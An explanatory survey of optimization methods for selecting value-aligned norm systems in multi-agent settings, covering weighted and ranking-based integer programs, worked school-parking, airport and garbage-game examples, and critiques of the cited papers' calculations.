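# Optimization methods for selecting and synthesizing value-aligned norm systems

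## What does it mean to choose norms by how well they serve values?

Multi-agent systems are groups of programs, robots or people that act in a shared environment and can interfere with one another. Some researchers treat choosing rules for such a group as an optimization problem. Someone states which values matter, such as safety or equality, and a computer searches for the set of rules that scores best on them. This approach can apply to warehouse robots or the residents of a town, although most published examples are small and artificial.

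A town council that regulates parking outside a primary school might forbid drivers to stop within 50 metres of the gate, oblige residents to display a permit, and set the fine for violations at 60 euros. Each of these is a norm, meaning a rule that a rule-maker imposes to oblige, permit or forbid an action, or to set a quantity such as a fine. In this example the rule-maker is the council; in a software system it is the designer or another program. The norms in force make up the norm system, which some papers call a "normative system". Habits that develop among drivers, such as waving children across the road, are conventions, which no rule-maker chooses.

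Drivers can ignore a no-stopping sign, but they cannot stop at the kerb if the council lines it with bollards. The ban is then a regimented norm, meaning that the system makes violation impossible. Software platforms can regiment norms easily by not offering the forbidden action. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, describe regimentation as the extreme case of enforcement, with a detection probability of 1. Certain detection is equivalent to regimentation only if the penalty is heavy enough to deter violations. A driver whom a camera always catches may still be willing to pay a five-euro fine for a convenient spot.

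The council also has a value system, which is a set of values ranked or weighted by importance. Suppose it cares about children's safety and drivers' convenience, and gives safety twice the weight.

Norms and values work differently in a calculation. A car either stands within 50 metres of the gate or it does not, whereas safety comes in degrees. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, build a model of regulation on this difference. They treat norms as constraints that conduct satisfies or violates, and values as objectives that conduct promotes to a greater or lesser extent. An agent in state s then picks the action

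a\*(s) = arg max v(s, a), subject to (s, a) being in the acceptable region.

Here v(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, "arg max" means the choice that makes the quantity after it largest, and the acceptable region contains every state-action pair that the norms allow. An agent with no norms simply maximizes v. If v is zero everywhere, all actions the norms allow are equally good.

One can turn a maximizer into a rule-follower by obliging it to take the best action in each state, or by forbidding every action whose value falls below some threshold. Sileno and Zurek call this translation lossy. The rule-follower can't revise its estimates when results surprise it, as the maximizer can. The rules may also exclude actions of high value. For example, the ban on stopping at the gate makes no exception for a parent collecting a child with a broken ankle. Sileno and Zurek therefore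 treat assessing norms as an ongoing task, because the norms in force may fail to promote the values behind them. Norm selection makes that assessment in advance, over many possible norm systems at once.

### The general problem and where to search

In the agent's problem the norms stay fixed and the action varies. The rule-maker varies the norms. Montes and Sierra write the rule-maker's problem as

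N\* = arg max Algn(N, V), over all norm systems N in the search space.

V is the set of values, and the alignment, Algn(N, V), is a number that measures how well the norm system N serves them. The search space contains every norm system the rule-maker will consider, and N\* is the one with the highest alignment. N\* may still serve the values poorly if no system in the search space serves them well.

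Some methods search through subsets of a list. The council collects candidate norms from its staff and residents, and the computer decides which to adopt. With 10 candidates there are 1,024 subsets, and with 40 there are more than a trillion. Many of the subsets make no sense, because norms can contradict or duplicate each other. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, give the example of border control at an airport, with five candidate norms:

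- everyone may cross freely
- everyone must register a passport
- everyone must fill in a form
- locals must fill in the form
- visitors must fill in the form

Free crossing conflicts with both passport registration and the general form. Registration and the general form serve the same purpose, and the general form covers what the two narrower forms require. Serramia and colleagues also rule out adopting both narrower forms together, since the general one could replace them. Only ten of the 32 subsets are acceptable, including the empty set. Oddly, their example of an acceptable choice combines free crossing for everyone with a form for locals. It is allowed because nobody recorded a conflict between those two norms, so the result depends a good deal on how carefully the rule-maker has described the relations between norms.

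Other methods keep the norms fixed and search over the numbers inside them. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, describe this as roughly the opposite of choosing a subset. A parametric norm is a norm with adjustable numbers. In one of their examples, the norm imposes a fine for illegal parking, and the search sets the amount. If the council considers fines from 0 to 200 euros and no-stopping zones from 10 to 100 metres, there are 18,291 combinations of whole numbers, and infinitely many if fractions are allowed. A search then has to try a setting, estimate its effects and move on to a more promising one, as Montes and Sierra do with the tax rates and fines of a simulated society.

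The two search spaces overlap. A parameter with only the values "on" and "off" turns a norm into a candidate for selection, and a council could list a 30-euro fine and a 60-euro fine as two incompatible candidates. Both kinds of search usually happen off-line, before the system starts to run, which suits a society whose members the rule-maker knows in advance. Where agents come and go, on-line methods adjust the norms during operation, for instance with a program that detects conflicts and revises the rules in response.

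### Scoring the action or the outcome

There are two main ways to compute alignment, and they rest on different views of what makes a norm good.

A rule-maker can judge a norm by the action it regulates. Parking at the school gate is bad for children's safety, so forbidding it promotes safety and permitting it demotes safety. A promotion function gives each pair of norm and value a score from -1 for strong demotion to 1 for strong promotion. Suppose the ban scores 0.8 on safety and -0.4 on convenience. If safety has double weight, the ban's total is 2 × 0.8 - 0.4 = 1.2. The score of a norm system is the sum of its norms' totals, and calculating it doesn't require a traffic simulation.

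Alternatively, the rule-maker can look at what happens once the norms are in force. This takes a semantics function, which grades a state of the world from -1 to 1 by how well it realizes a value. For safety, the council might grade a month without near-misses at the gate as 1 and a month with twenty or more as -1. The count of near-misses is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value. Montes and Sierra define alignment as the expected grade of the state in which the society ends up:

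Algn(N, v) = E[ f(out(P)) ].

P is a random path, a sequence of states that the society can pass through under the norms N. The function out picks the last state of the path, f is the semantics function for the value v, and E is the average over all such paths. In practice, a computer estimates this average by simulating a large sample of paths of fixed length. If three runs ended with grades of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, the estimate would be 0.4, though a reliable estimate would need far more runs.

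Montes and Sierra adapted this from a model in *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) that grades each step of a path instead of its end. In this model, a norm changes which state follows an action. For example, payday raises a worker's money from x to x plus the salary if there are no taxes, but to x plus 0.8 of the salary under a 20% income tax. Sierra, Osman and colleagues score each transition by how much better or worse the new state is with respect to a value, again from -1 to 1, and average the scores over all the transitions on all the paths.

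The two definitions are more similar than they look. If "how much better" is the new state's grade minus the old one's, the intermediate grades cancel, and the average is the total improvement divided by the number of steps. A norm system that passes through terrible states on the way to a good one then scores as well as one that gets there smoothly. Montes and Sierra mention that grading every state along the path and taking the average or the minimum would fix this, but their own definition grades only the final state.

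They call their view consequentialist because it judges norms by their results. They call the approach of Serramia and colleagues implicitly deontological, after the ethical theories that judge conduct by duties and rules. That label fits how the calculation runs, but I would not rely on it too heavily, because Serramia and colleagues relate a norm to a value when the norm's goal promotes or demotes that value, and a goal is already a statement about results.

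(The last sentence above came out garbled and should read: "The label fits how the calculation runs, but less well where the numbers come from: Serramia and colleagues relate a norm to a value when the norm's goal promotes or demotes that value, and a goal is already a statement about results.")

Scoring actions is appealing partly for practical reasons. It needs no simulator, and a resident who disagrees with the 0.8 can challenge that number directly. Conduct is also easier to monitor than results, which, as Sileno and Zurek note, may arrive late and be hard to attribute. A warden can see a car at the gate, but it may take years of accident records to show whether the ban made children safer.

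The case for scoring outcomes is that norms have effects beyond the action they name. Parents who cannot stop at the gate may double-park around the corner, and a score for "parking at the gate" would miss that. Sierra and colleagues also object that earlier work on norm selection takes the degree of support as given, with no model for calculating it. That objection is fair, but outcome scoring also requires someone to supply a believable simulation of the drivers and a formula for "safety". Montes and Sierra accept that their method cannot handle a value until the designer has written such a formula. A promotion function probably loses little for a norm whose point is the act itself, such as a ban on reading other people's medical records. For a tax rate, it is hard to see how anyone could assign the degree of support without forecasting the results.

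### From robot traffic to moral values

Research on finding good norms began with the problem of preventing collisions between robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each with its own programmer. No one person could program them all, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little done. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, such as keeping to the right of a path, which every programmer obeys and expects others to obey.

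One theoretical test of the idea uses robots on an n-by-n grid. The simplest law makes every robot follow the same closed route through all the cells. This prevents collisions, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot may need 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it. A more flexible law lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the cells, with first-come-first-served junctions. Robots can then travel close to their best routes, but they must be able to detect their immediate neighbours.

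Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that finding a useful law automatically is, in general, NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows such an algorithm, but NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical instances are manageable.

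Often several laws would work, so researchers needed a way to choose among them. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) proposed choosing stable laws, which no agent has a reason to break while the others keep them. The idea is close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Such an equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as when all parents drive their children to school because the traffic makes walking dangerous. Unlike the usual agents, Tennenholtz's maximize their worst-case payoff. He found that in some situations the only stable laws are ones that leave agents some choice, and that in others no stable law exists.

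Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, added two criteria, minimality and simplicity. A law is minimal if no other law achieves the same goals with only some of its restrictions, and simple if agents need few capabilities to follow it. For vehicles on a circular track, "always move clockwise" prevents collisions and gets each one to its station, but leaves the vehicles nothing to decide. They considered calling a law optimal when it brings the designer the most utility, as economists do, but preferred minimality because it leaves agents free to adapt when their goals or surroundings change.

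*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) treats a norm system as better the more preferred the values it supports. It also aims to represent as many of the candidate norms as possible and to keep costs within a budget. These aims conflict. A norm system is Pareto optimal if no other available system improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. A cheap system that represents few norms and an expensive one that represents many can both be Pareto optimal, so the rule-maker still has to decide how much representation is worth paying for.

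Serramia and colleagues showed that choosing a norm system is NP-hard even without considering values. Their proof takes any network and treats each point as a norm and each link as an incompatibility. The largest compatible norm system is then the largest set of points with no links between them, and finding that set is a classic hard problem. They still solve the norm selection problem with standard optimization software, by representing each norm as a yes-or-no variable.

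## How is the best subset chosen from a list of candidate norms?

A rule-maker with a list of candidate norms can write the choice as a binary integer program, an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables, a linear objective and linear constraints. Each norm n has a variable x(n), which is 1 if the rule-maker adopts the norm and 0 otherwise. Commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi then search for the best combination and, if they run to completion, prove that no better one exists.

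Researchers weighed what a set of rules achieves against its cost before they took moral values into account. In *Optimal Social Laws* (2010), Thomas Ågotnes and Michael Wooldridge turned the design of a social law into an optimization problem by giving the designer several objectives of different worth and assigning a cost to implementing the law. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* applied a similar trade-off to lists of candidate norms, and Serramia and colleagues added moral values to it in 2018.

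### The constraints and the objective

Most constraints in the 2018 program concern pairs of norms. If norms n and m are incompatible, the program contains the inequality

x(n) + x(m) ≤ 1,

so at most one of the two variables can be 1. The same inequality applies to norms that can substitute for each other, and to a general norm paired with any narrower norm that it covers. Substitution works through chains. If a form can replace passport registration and an interview can replace the form, the rule-maker may adopt only one of the three. A further constraint applies to each general norm with k narrower norms directly below it, of which at most k - 1 can be in force. At the airport border, this constraint stops the rule-maker from adopting both the form for locals and the form for visitors. Finally, the adopted norms must not cost more than the budget b. Costs can include political damage as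 well as money, provided that someone can put a number on it.

The objective adds up three terms:

wr × R / Rmax + wc × (y - C / b) + wv × U / Vmax.

R is the representation power of the adopted norms, C their cost and U their value support. The rule-maker chooses the weights wr, wc and wv, which sum to 1. A norm's representation power includes the norm itself and the narrower norms it covers, and Rmax is the total for all norms that no other norm covers. The representation term favours adopting many norms, whereas Fitoussi and Tennenholtz looked for laws with as few restrictions as possible. Serramia and colleagues assume that every norm on the list is acceptable in itself. This assumption may suit a public consultation, where each norm is somebody's proposal, better than a robotic warehouse.

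The variable y is 0 if the rule-maker adopts no norms and 1 otherwise. It prevents an empty norm system from being chosen just because it has no cost. As a side effect, a single norm that costs nothing and serves no value earns the full weight wc. With equal weights, a low-cost norm that slightly demotes the society's values can score higher than having no norms.

To compute value support, the program multiplies a norm's promotion score for each value by the utility of that value and adds the results. The utility of a value is a random number between 0 and 1 plus the utilities of the values immediately below it in the ranking. A more preferred value therefore always has a higher utility, and the random numbers break ties and determine how much higher the utility is. Suppose that the town council ranks safety directly above convenience. If the random numbers are 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for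 convenience, the utilities are 1 and 0.9. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the utilities are 1 and 0.1. Closing the street to cars might score 0.4 on safety and -0.8 on convenience. Its value support would then be -0.32 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, so whether the norm looks good would depend on chance.

### Checking the border-control example

In the airport example, the society has two values, free movement and safety, and prefers free movement. Free crossing scores 1 on free movement and -1 on safety, while the other four norms each score -1 on free movement and 1 on safety. Representation and cost have zero weight. Serramia and colleagues report two optimal norm systems. One combines free crossing with the form for locals, and the other combines it with the form for visitors.

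If both random numbers are 0.5, safety has a utility of 0.5 and free movement has a utility of 1. Free crossing then has a value support of 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, and each of the other four norms has -0.5. The normalizer Vmax is the sum of all five candidates' value supports, 0.5 - 4 × 0.5 = -1.5. The table covers all ten acceptable norm systems.

| Norm system | Value support | After division by Vmax | Value support if demotion counts as zero |
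|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free crossing | 0.5 | -0.33 | 1 |
| Free crossing and one narrow form | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Any other single norm | -0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Passport registration and one narrow form | -1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Free crossing alone scores higher than the reported optimum, which scores no higher than having no norms. Dividing by Vmax, which is negative, also reverses the ranking, so the formula as written selects passport registration plus a form for a society that prefers free movement. Different random numbers would not change the winner in any column.

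The reported answer is correct if demotion counts as zero. It was probably calculated that way, since the diagram of the example leaves demotion out "for simplicity". Dividing by the sum of the absolute values would fix the sign problem. The mistake doesn't affect the solver experiments with values, because Serramia and colleagues set all support scores to 1 there.

### From judging an action to scoring a norm

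*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) drops the random numbers, the normalizer, representation and cost. Its program therefore maximizes only the total alignment of the adopted norms, subject to the constraints on incompatible and overlapping norms. The paper's main addition is a way to calculate promotion scores, which the 2018 program takes as given.

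The calculation starts with two judgements of an action for each value. The number p is how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and q is how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Both run from -1 to 1, where negative numbers mean blame, and they cannot both be positive or both be negative. The linear promotion function turns them into a score for a norm:

- an obligation scores (p - q) / 2
- a prohibition scores -(p - q) / 2
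- a permission scores k × (p - q) / 2, where the rule-maker sets k between 0 and 1

For example, if stopping at the school gate has p = -1 and q = 0.6 for safety, banning it scores 0.8. A low k favours obligations over permissions. Other functions are possible, but Serramia and colleagues require that permitting and obliging an action never affect a value in opposite directions, that prohibiting it never affects a value in the same direction as permitting or obliging it, and that norms about a neutral action score zero.

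Each value then needs a relevance, a number that expresses its rank. The lowest rank gets 1, and each higher rank gets 1 plus the sum of the relevances of all lower ranks, so the relevances are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A norm's alignment is the sum of its promotion scores, each multiplied by the relevance of the corresponding value.

Serramia and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which agents walk between two places and find garbage in their way. Of the game's two values, civility ranks above timeliness, so their relevances are 2 and 1, respectively. The rule-maker can adopt at most one of three candidate norms. The scores below use k = 1.

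| Norm | Civility (p, q) | Timeliness (p, q) | Promotion of civility | Promotion of timeliness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit kicking garbage aside | -1, 1 | 1, -1 | -1 | 1 | -1 |
| Oblige agents to clean garbage in their way | 0.8, 0 | -0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.3 |
| Oblige agents to clean all garbage they see | 1, 0 | -1, 1 | 0.5 | -1 | 0 |

Cleaning the garbage in one's way wins, with 2 × 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.3. This depends on counting civility exactly twice as much as timeliness, although the ranking says only that civility matters more. If civility counts r times as much, the scores are 1 - r for the permission, 0.4r - 0.5 for cleaning what is in the way and 0.5r - 1 for cleaning everything. The recommendation then changes at three points:

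- below r = 1, permit kicking
- between 1 and 1.25, adopt no norm, because all three scores are negative
- between 1.25 and 5, oblige agents to clean what is in their way
- above 5, oblige them to clean everything they see

The doubling rule can push r past one of these points for reasons unrelated to garbage. Suppose the society adds privacy and tradition to its list and ranks them between civility and timeliness. Civility's relevance rises to 8, and the scores become -7 for the permission, 2.7 for cleaning what is in the way and 3 for cleaning everything. Agents must now clean up all the garbage they see, although nobody has changed their mind about civility or timeliness. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal relevance function. In a real application, it would make sense to ask people directly how much of one value they would give up for another.

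The promotion function matters as much as the weights. Under the linear function, obliging a praiseworthy action always scores at least as high as permitting it. Serramia Amoros (2021) objects in the doctoral thesis *Value-aligned norm selection* that some actions are supererogatory, meaning good to perform but not wrong to skip. Giving to charity is an example, and few people would want to make it compulsory. Serramia Amoros therefore proposes a second promotion function, which multiplies an obligation's score for a praiseworthy action by how blameworthy it is to skip that action.

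In the table above, skipping the cleaning is neutral for civility, so under this second function the civility scores of both cleaning obligations fall to zero. Their alignments drop to -0.5 and -1. The alignment of the permission to kick garbage stays negative, so the best choice is to have no norms. Whether agents have to clean therefore depends on which of two defensible promotion functions is used.

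Serramia Amoros uses the second function on a longer list of norms, in a version of the game where throwing garbage aside can hurt another agent. If civility ranks higher, the program bans throwing garbage and permits taking it to a bin. If timeliness ranks higher, it obliges agents to throw the garbage aside. If the values rank equally, it permits throwing only when nobody is nearby. The obligation to throw is a strange rule for any society, but the value system contains only civility and timeliness, so the possible injury counts only through its effect on the civility score.

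### Why the problem is hard, and how long solvers take

If norms were unrelated and there were no budget, the rule-maker could simply adopt every norm with a positive score. Incompatibilities between norms make the problem hard. In the 2018 proof of NP-hardness, which leaves out values, a network's points become norms and its links become incompatibilities. Serramia Amoros uses the same reduction for the version that considers only values, and gives every norm the same positive alignment.

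Suppose every norm is an obligation, there is a single value with relevance 1, and each action is judged fully praiseworthy to perform (p = 1) and fully blameworthy to skip (q = -1). Each obligation then scores (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, and the alignment of a norm system equals the number of norms in it. The best norm system is therefore the largest set of points with no links between them, called a maximum independent set.

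Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) similarly prove, in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, that finding a social law is NP-complete even if its conditions can refer to what groups of agents can bring about.

In 2018, Serramia and colleagues measured how long typical problems take by solving 27,000 artificial ones on an ordinary desktop computer. The lists contained 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms. For each length, they generated 100 problems for every combination of ten structures of general and narrow norms, three levels of incompatibility and three budgets. They weighted representation and cost equally and left out values. The hardest cases took on average at most 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000.

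The budget had little effect on solving times, which depended mainly on the ratio of generalization relations to incompatibilities and rose steeply as this ratio approached zero. Serramia and colleagues explain that adopting a general norm rules out all the narrower norms below it, so the solver has less to search. However, their generator created more incompatibilities whenever it created fewer generalizations, so this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

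Serramia Amoros later varied them separately in 10,000 problems with 500 norms each. Most took less than half a second to solve. The hard problems were mostly those where about 10% of all pairs of norms were related, and solving times rose with the share of incompatibilities among the relations. Problems with very few relations are easier because there is little to check, and those with very many are easier because few acceptable norm systems are left. For 5,000 norms, easy problems took less than 10 seconds and medium ones less than a minute. Hard problems with more than 3,000 norms ran past the one-hour limit, so the 280 seconds from 2018 is not an upper bound for lists of 5,000 norms.

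Including values adds little to these times. In a separate experiment on problems without generalizations, which are the hardest kind, the median time for 5,000 norms rose 14%, from 199 seconds without values to 227 seconds with randomly assigned ones. The text of the 2018 paper gives an increase of up to 20%. When at least half of the norms supported only the less preferred values, the median fell to about 191 seconds, because the solver could discard low-scoring norms early.

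For most practical lists, identifying how the norms relate to each other will probably take longer than computing the best subset. Serramia and colleagues suggest using their method for Parlement et Citoyens, a French website where 11 consultations had produced 1,411 proposals for legislation by November 2017. CPLEX could probably handle a list that long in seconds or minutes. But 1,411 proposals form 994,755 pairs, and someone has to decide which of them conflict or overlap. Treating each consultation separately would leave far fewer pairs to check, but it would miss conflicts between consultations. Serramia and colleagues leave discovering these relations automatically to future work.

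### A test on European survey data

The judgements in the garbage game are invented. In 2023, Serramia and colleagues showed how real ones could come from the European Values Study, a survey that asks people across Europe about their values every nine years. They used 2017 answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic to choose whether to permit or prohibit each of two actions, adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce. The two values were religion and permissiveness.

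Serramia and colleagues divided the respondents in each country into those who called religion important and those who did not. The relevance of religion is the share of respondents in the first group, and the relevance of permissiveness is the share in the second. Each group's average answers, rescaled to run from -1 to 1, are the judgements for the corresponding value. The adoption judgement comes from a question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and the divorce judgement from one about whether divorce can be justified. They also assume that skipping an action is exactly as bad as performing it is good.

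| Country | Share of religious respondents | Adoption: religious, others | Divorce: religious, others | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.44, 0.61 | 0.56, 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Albania | 72% | -0.64, -0.58 | -0.33, -0.18 | -0.62 | -0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 22% | -0.09, 0.12 | 0.01, 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Prohibiting an action has the same score as permitting it, but with the opposite sign. The method therefore recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. Serramia and colleagues conclude that the recommended norms depend on the value system, and that choosing them requires knowing how a society interprets its values as well as how it ranks them. Sweden and the Czech Republic both rank permissiveness above religion, but religious respondents in the two countries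 judge adoption quite differently.

Sweden's score for permitting adoption is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. This sum weights each group's average by the group's share of the sample, so it equals the average answer of the whole sample. The same holds for every score in the table, apart from small effects of missing answers. The two values therefore don't affect the scores. The program permits an action if the average respondent leans towards approving of it, so an opinion poll would have given the same recommendations.

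The definitions of the values also produce some odd judgements. In Albania, permissiveness counts against both adoption and divorce, because the method equates it with whatever the non-religious respondents think. The survey questions match the norms only loosely, since a person may doubt that same-sex couples are equally good parents and still oppose banning them from adopting. Serramia and colleagues present the case as an illustration and do not defend these assumptions in their paper. The case shows that the software can process survey data, but it is weak evidence that the result captures a society's values. A minority has no protection from the average opinion unless the rule-maker keeps certain norms off the list.

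### What a sum of scores leaves out

The program adds up the scores of single norms, so it cannot represent how norms strengthen or weaken each other's effects. A no-stopping zone and a warden to enforce it could make the school gate much safer, though either one alone may achieve little. But two measures that each prevent most near-misses don't prevent twice as many when the council adopts both.

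A standard technique can add such effects for pairs. The rule-maker introduces another yes-or-no variable z with the constraints

z ≤ x(zone), z ≤ x(warden), z ≥ x(zone) + x(warden) - 1.

These constraints make z equal to 1 exactly when both norms are in force, so the objective can include a bonus or penalty for z. Solvers handle this easily, but 40 candidate norms could need up to 780 such variables, one for each pair, and groups of three or more would need further variables. Estimating the bonuses and penalties also requires forecasting what the norms do together, which is a reason to score simulated outcomes instead.

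Adding up scores can also reward splitting a norm into parts. Suppose a form for all passengers, a form for locals and a form for visitors each score 1. The two narrow forms together impose the same duties as the general one, but score 2. The 2018 program forbids adopting both narrow forms. The 2023 program has no such constraint, so the rule-maker has to give narrower norms lower scores to prevent double counting.

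The method assumes that the scores are right. In the garbage game, lowering the praiseworthiness of cleaning up garbage in one's way from 0.8 to 0.4 changes the alignment of that obligation from 0.3 to -0.1, and the program no longer selects it. Serramia and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value, and call their approach inherently utilitarian. They also assume that the rule-maker already knows the society's value system and has a list of candidate norms. If norms emerge from agents' behaviour instead, the method can only measure how well those norms fit the values.

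Serramia Amoros adds that summing alignment scores favours quantity over quality. If a norm with an alignment of 0.9 is incompatible with ten norms that score 0.1 each, the program drops the excellent norm and adopts the ten mediocre ones. The thesis treats this as a defect for moral values and develops an alternative that uses only rankings, so that one excellent norm outweighs any number of mediocre ones.

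## How can norms be chosen when only a ranking of values is known?

A council can rank safety above convenience without deciding how much convenience it would give up for a safer street. Weighted selection requires numerical weights that set this trade-off, so someone has to invent them.

Suppose the council has three candidate norms for the half-hour before school starts:

- close the street to cars
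- permit parents to stop at the gate
- permit deliveries to the shops in the street

The closure promotes safety, and each permission promotes convenience. The closure is incompatible with either permission, so the council must choose between the closure and the two permissions. If safety counts r times as much as convenience, and each norm scores 1 on the value it promotes, the closure scores r and the two permissions together score 2.

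The ranking implies only that r is greater than 1. Under the doubling rule r is exactly 2, so the two options tie and the solver may return either. Under the 2018 program's random utilities, the solver chooses the closure only if the random number for safety is larger than the one for convenience, which happens half the time.

In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), the rule-maker only has to rank the values, with ties allowed, and state which values each norm promotes, not how strongly. The method uses the ranking of values to rank the norms, then uses the ranking of norms to rank the norm systems. *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to other problems that involve choosing a set of items from a list,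 such as deciding which students should receive scholarships.

### From values to norms

The first step uses lex-cel, short for "lexicographic excellence", which Giulia Bernardi, Roberto Lucchetti and Stefano Moretti developed to rank individuals using only a ranking of the groups they belong to. The 2021 version gives each norm a list of counts, starting with the number of top-ranked values that the norm promotes, then the number of second-ranked values, and so on. When two norms are compared, the one with the larger count at the first position where their lists differ ranks higher.

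The closure promotes one top-ranked value and no second-ranked value, so its list is (1, 0). Each permission has the list (0, 1). The closure therefore ranks first, and the permissions tie for second. If the council added clean air as a third, lowest-ranked value, a norm that promoted only safety (1, 0, 0) would still rank above one that promoted both convenience and clean air (0, 1, 1).

The 2020 version replaces each value with the set of norms that promote it, ranks those sets as the values are ranked, and counts how often each norm appears at each level. This usually gives the same answer as counting the values directly, but it can fail when two values are promoted by exactly the same norms. Suppose norm A alone promotes the first and third values, and norm B alone promotes the second. A's set must then rank at least as high as B's because of the first value, and at least as low because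 of the third, so the two norms tie even though only A promotes the top value. Counting the values directly avoids this tie.

### From norms to norm systems

The second step, anti-lex-cel, repeats the counting for norm systems. Each norm system gets a list of how many of its norms are in the first rank, the second rank, and so on, and the method compares these lists alphabetically, as before. The table shows this for the seven non-empty norm systems in the example. Its last two columns show the totals from the integer program described below and from weighted selection.

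| Norm system | Norms in each rank | Acceptable? | Total in the ranked program | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three norms | (1, 2) | no | 5 | r + 2 |
| Closure and one permission | (1, 1) | no | 4 | r + 1 |
| Closure | (1, 0) | yes | 3 | r |
| Both permissions | (0, 2) | yes | 2 | 2 |
| One permission | (0, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 |

The closure is the highest-ranked acceptable norm system, so the council closes the street. Weighted selection also selects the closure if r is above 2, but selects the permissions if r is below 2. If the closure were incompatible with only one of the permissions, both methods would select the closure and the other permission. If the council ranked safety and convenience equally, all three norms would tie, and anti-lex-cel would select the two permissions because they form the larger set.

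In 2021, Serramia and colleagues proved that anti-lex-cel is the only way of ranking sets that satisfies four axioms:

- a set containing one norm beats a set containing one lower-ranked norm
- the names of the norms make no difference
- if one set is at least as good as another, adding norms to it makes it strictly better
- if one set is strictly better than another, it stays better when the other gains norms that all rank below every norm in the first set

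Only the fourth axiom is controversial. It implies that because the closure ranks above one permission, it also ranks above two permissions, or two hundred. Serramia and colleagues show that the other three axioms don't require this. A rule that always prefers the larger set, and uses the ranking of norms only to compare single norms, satisfies all three but would choose the two permissions over the closure.

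### Writing the ranking as an integer program

Listing every norm system is impractical for long lists, so both papers convert the ranking into a binary integer program with the usual constraints. Norms in the lowest rank get a coefficient of 1. Every other norm gets 1 plus the sum of the coefficients of all lower-ranked norms. In the example, each permission gets 1 and the closure gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the program maximizes

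3 × x(closure) + x(stopping) + x(deliveries).

The program always agrees with anti-lex-cel. If two norm systems contain different numbers of norms in some rank, the one with more norms in the highest such rank has the higher total. It gains at least one extra coefficient in that rank, while the other system can gain only from lower ranks, where all the norms together are worth 1 less than that coefficient. Two systems with the same number of norms in every rank have the same total. The totals therefore put all norm systems in the same order as anti-lex-cel, so the best acceptable system is the same under both methods, whatever the constraints.

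Serramia and colleagues illustrate the coefficients with a school that awards three scholarships to eight students. The school values academic excellence most, then good behaviour and helping staff equally, then punctuality. The students fall into six ranks of one or two, and the coefficients are 1, 2, 4, 12, 36 and 72.

The coefficients can get very large. A norm's coefficient is the product of (n + 1) over all lower ranks, where n is the number of norms in each rank. For 500 norms in five ranks of 100, the largest coefficient is 101⁴, or about 104 million. For 500 norms in 50 ranks of 10, it is 11⁴⁹, which has 52 digits. Even a short list of values can produce many ranks, because ten strictly ranked values allow 1,023 combinations for a norm to promote.

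Integer programming solvers normally use floating-point numbers, which cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³ exactly. If no two norms tie, the coefficients are powers of 2, and 54 norms are enough to exceed this limit. Problems can start with fewer norms, because CPLEX and Gurobi by default stop once they find a solution within 0.01% of the best possible total. Without ties, the fifteenth norm's coefficient is less than 0.01% of the first norm's, so the solver may wrongly leave out a norm. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 paper tests the encoding on long lists. It is safer to solve one program per rank. The first maximizes the number of top-ranked norms, the second keeps that number fixed and maximizes the number in the next rank, and so on.

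### What the lexicographic rule costs

Serramia and colleagues compare ranked and weighted selection in a larger version of their airport example, with seven candidate norms. One norm lets everyone cross freely, which promotes free movement. The other six promote safety and are incompatible with the first, and at most three of them can be in force together. Free movement ranks above safety. With every random number set to 1, the 2018 rule gives free movement a utility of 2 and safety a utility of 1. Weighted selection adopts three safety norms, because their total utility of 3 exceeds the 2 for free crossing, while ranked selection adopts free crossing. Serramia and colleagues conclude that the weighted result goes against the society's preferences.

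That conclusion is too strong, because a society can prefer free movement to safety and still think that three safety measures are worth more than one permission to cross. The ranking doesn't determine whether they are, so the lexicographic rule and the weights both rely on an assumption. The lexicographic rule has the advantage that it always gives the same answer, and its assumption is stated in the fourth axiom, where the rule-maker can read it.

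Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, trace the problem to the additivity of utilities, as Serramia Amoros does. Their own integer program also adds numbers, but it avoids the problem because its coefficients are large enough for the list at hand. In the school example, the closure counts three times as much as a permission, and with fifty permissions it would count 51 times as much. Few councils would give up fifty conveniences for even the smallest safety gain.

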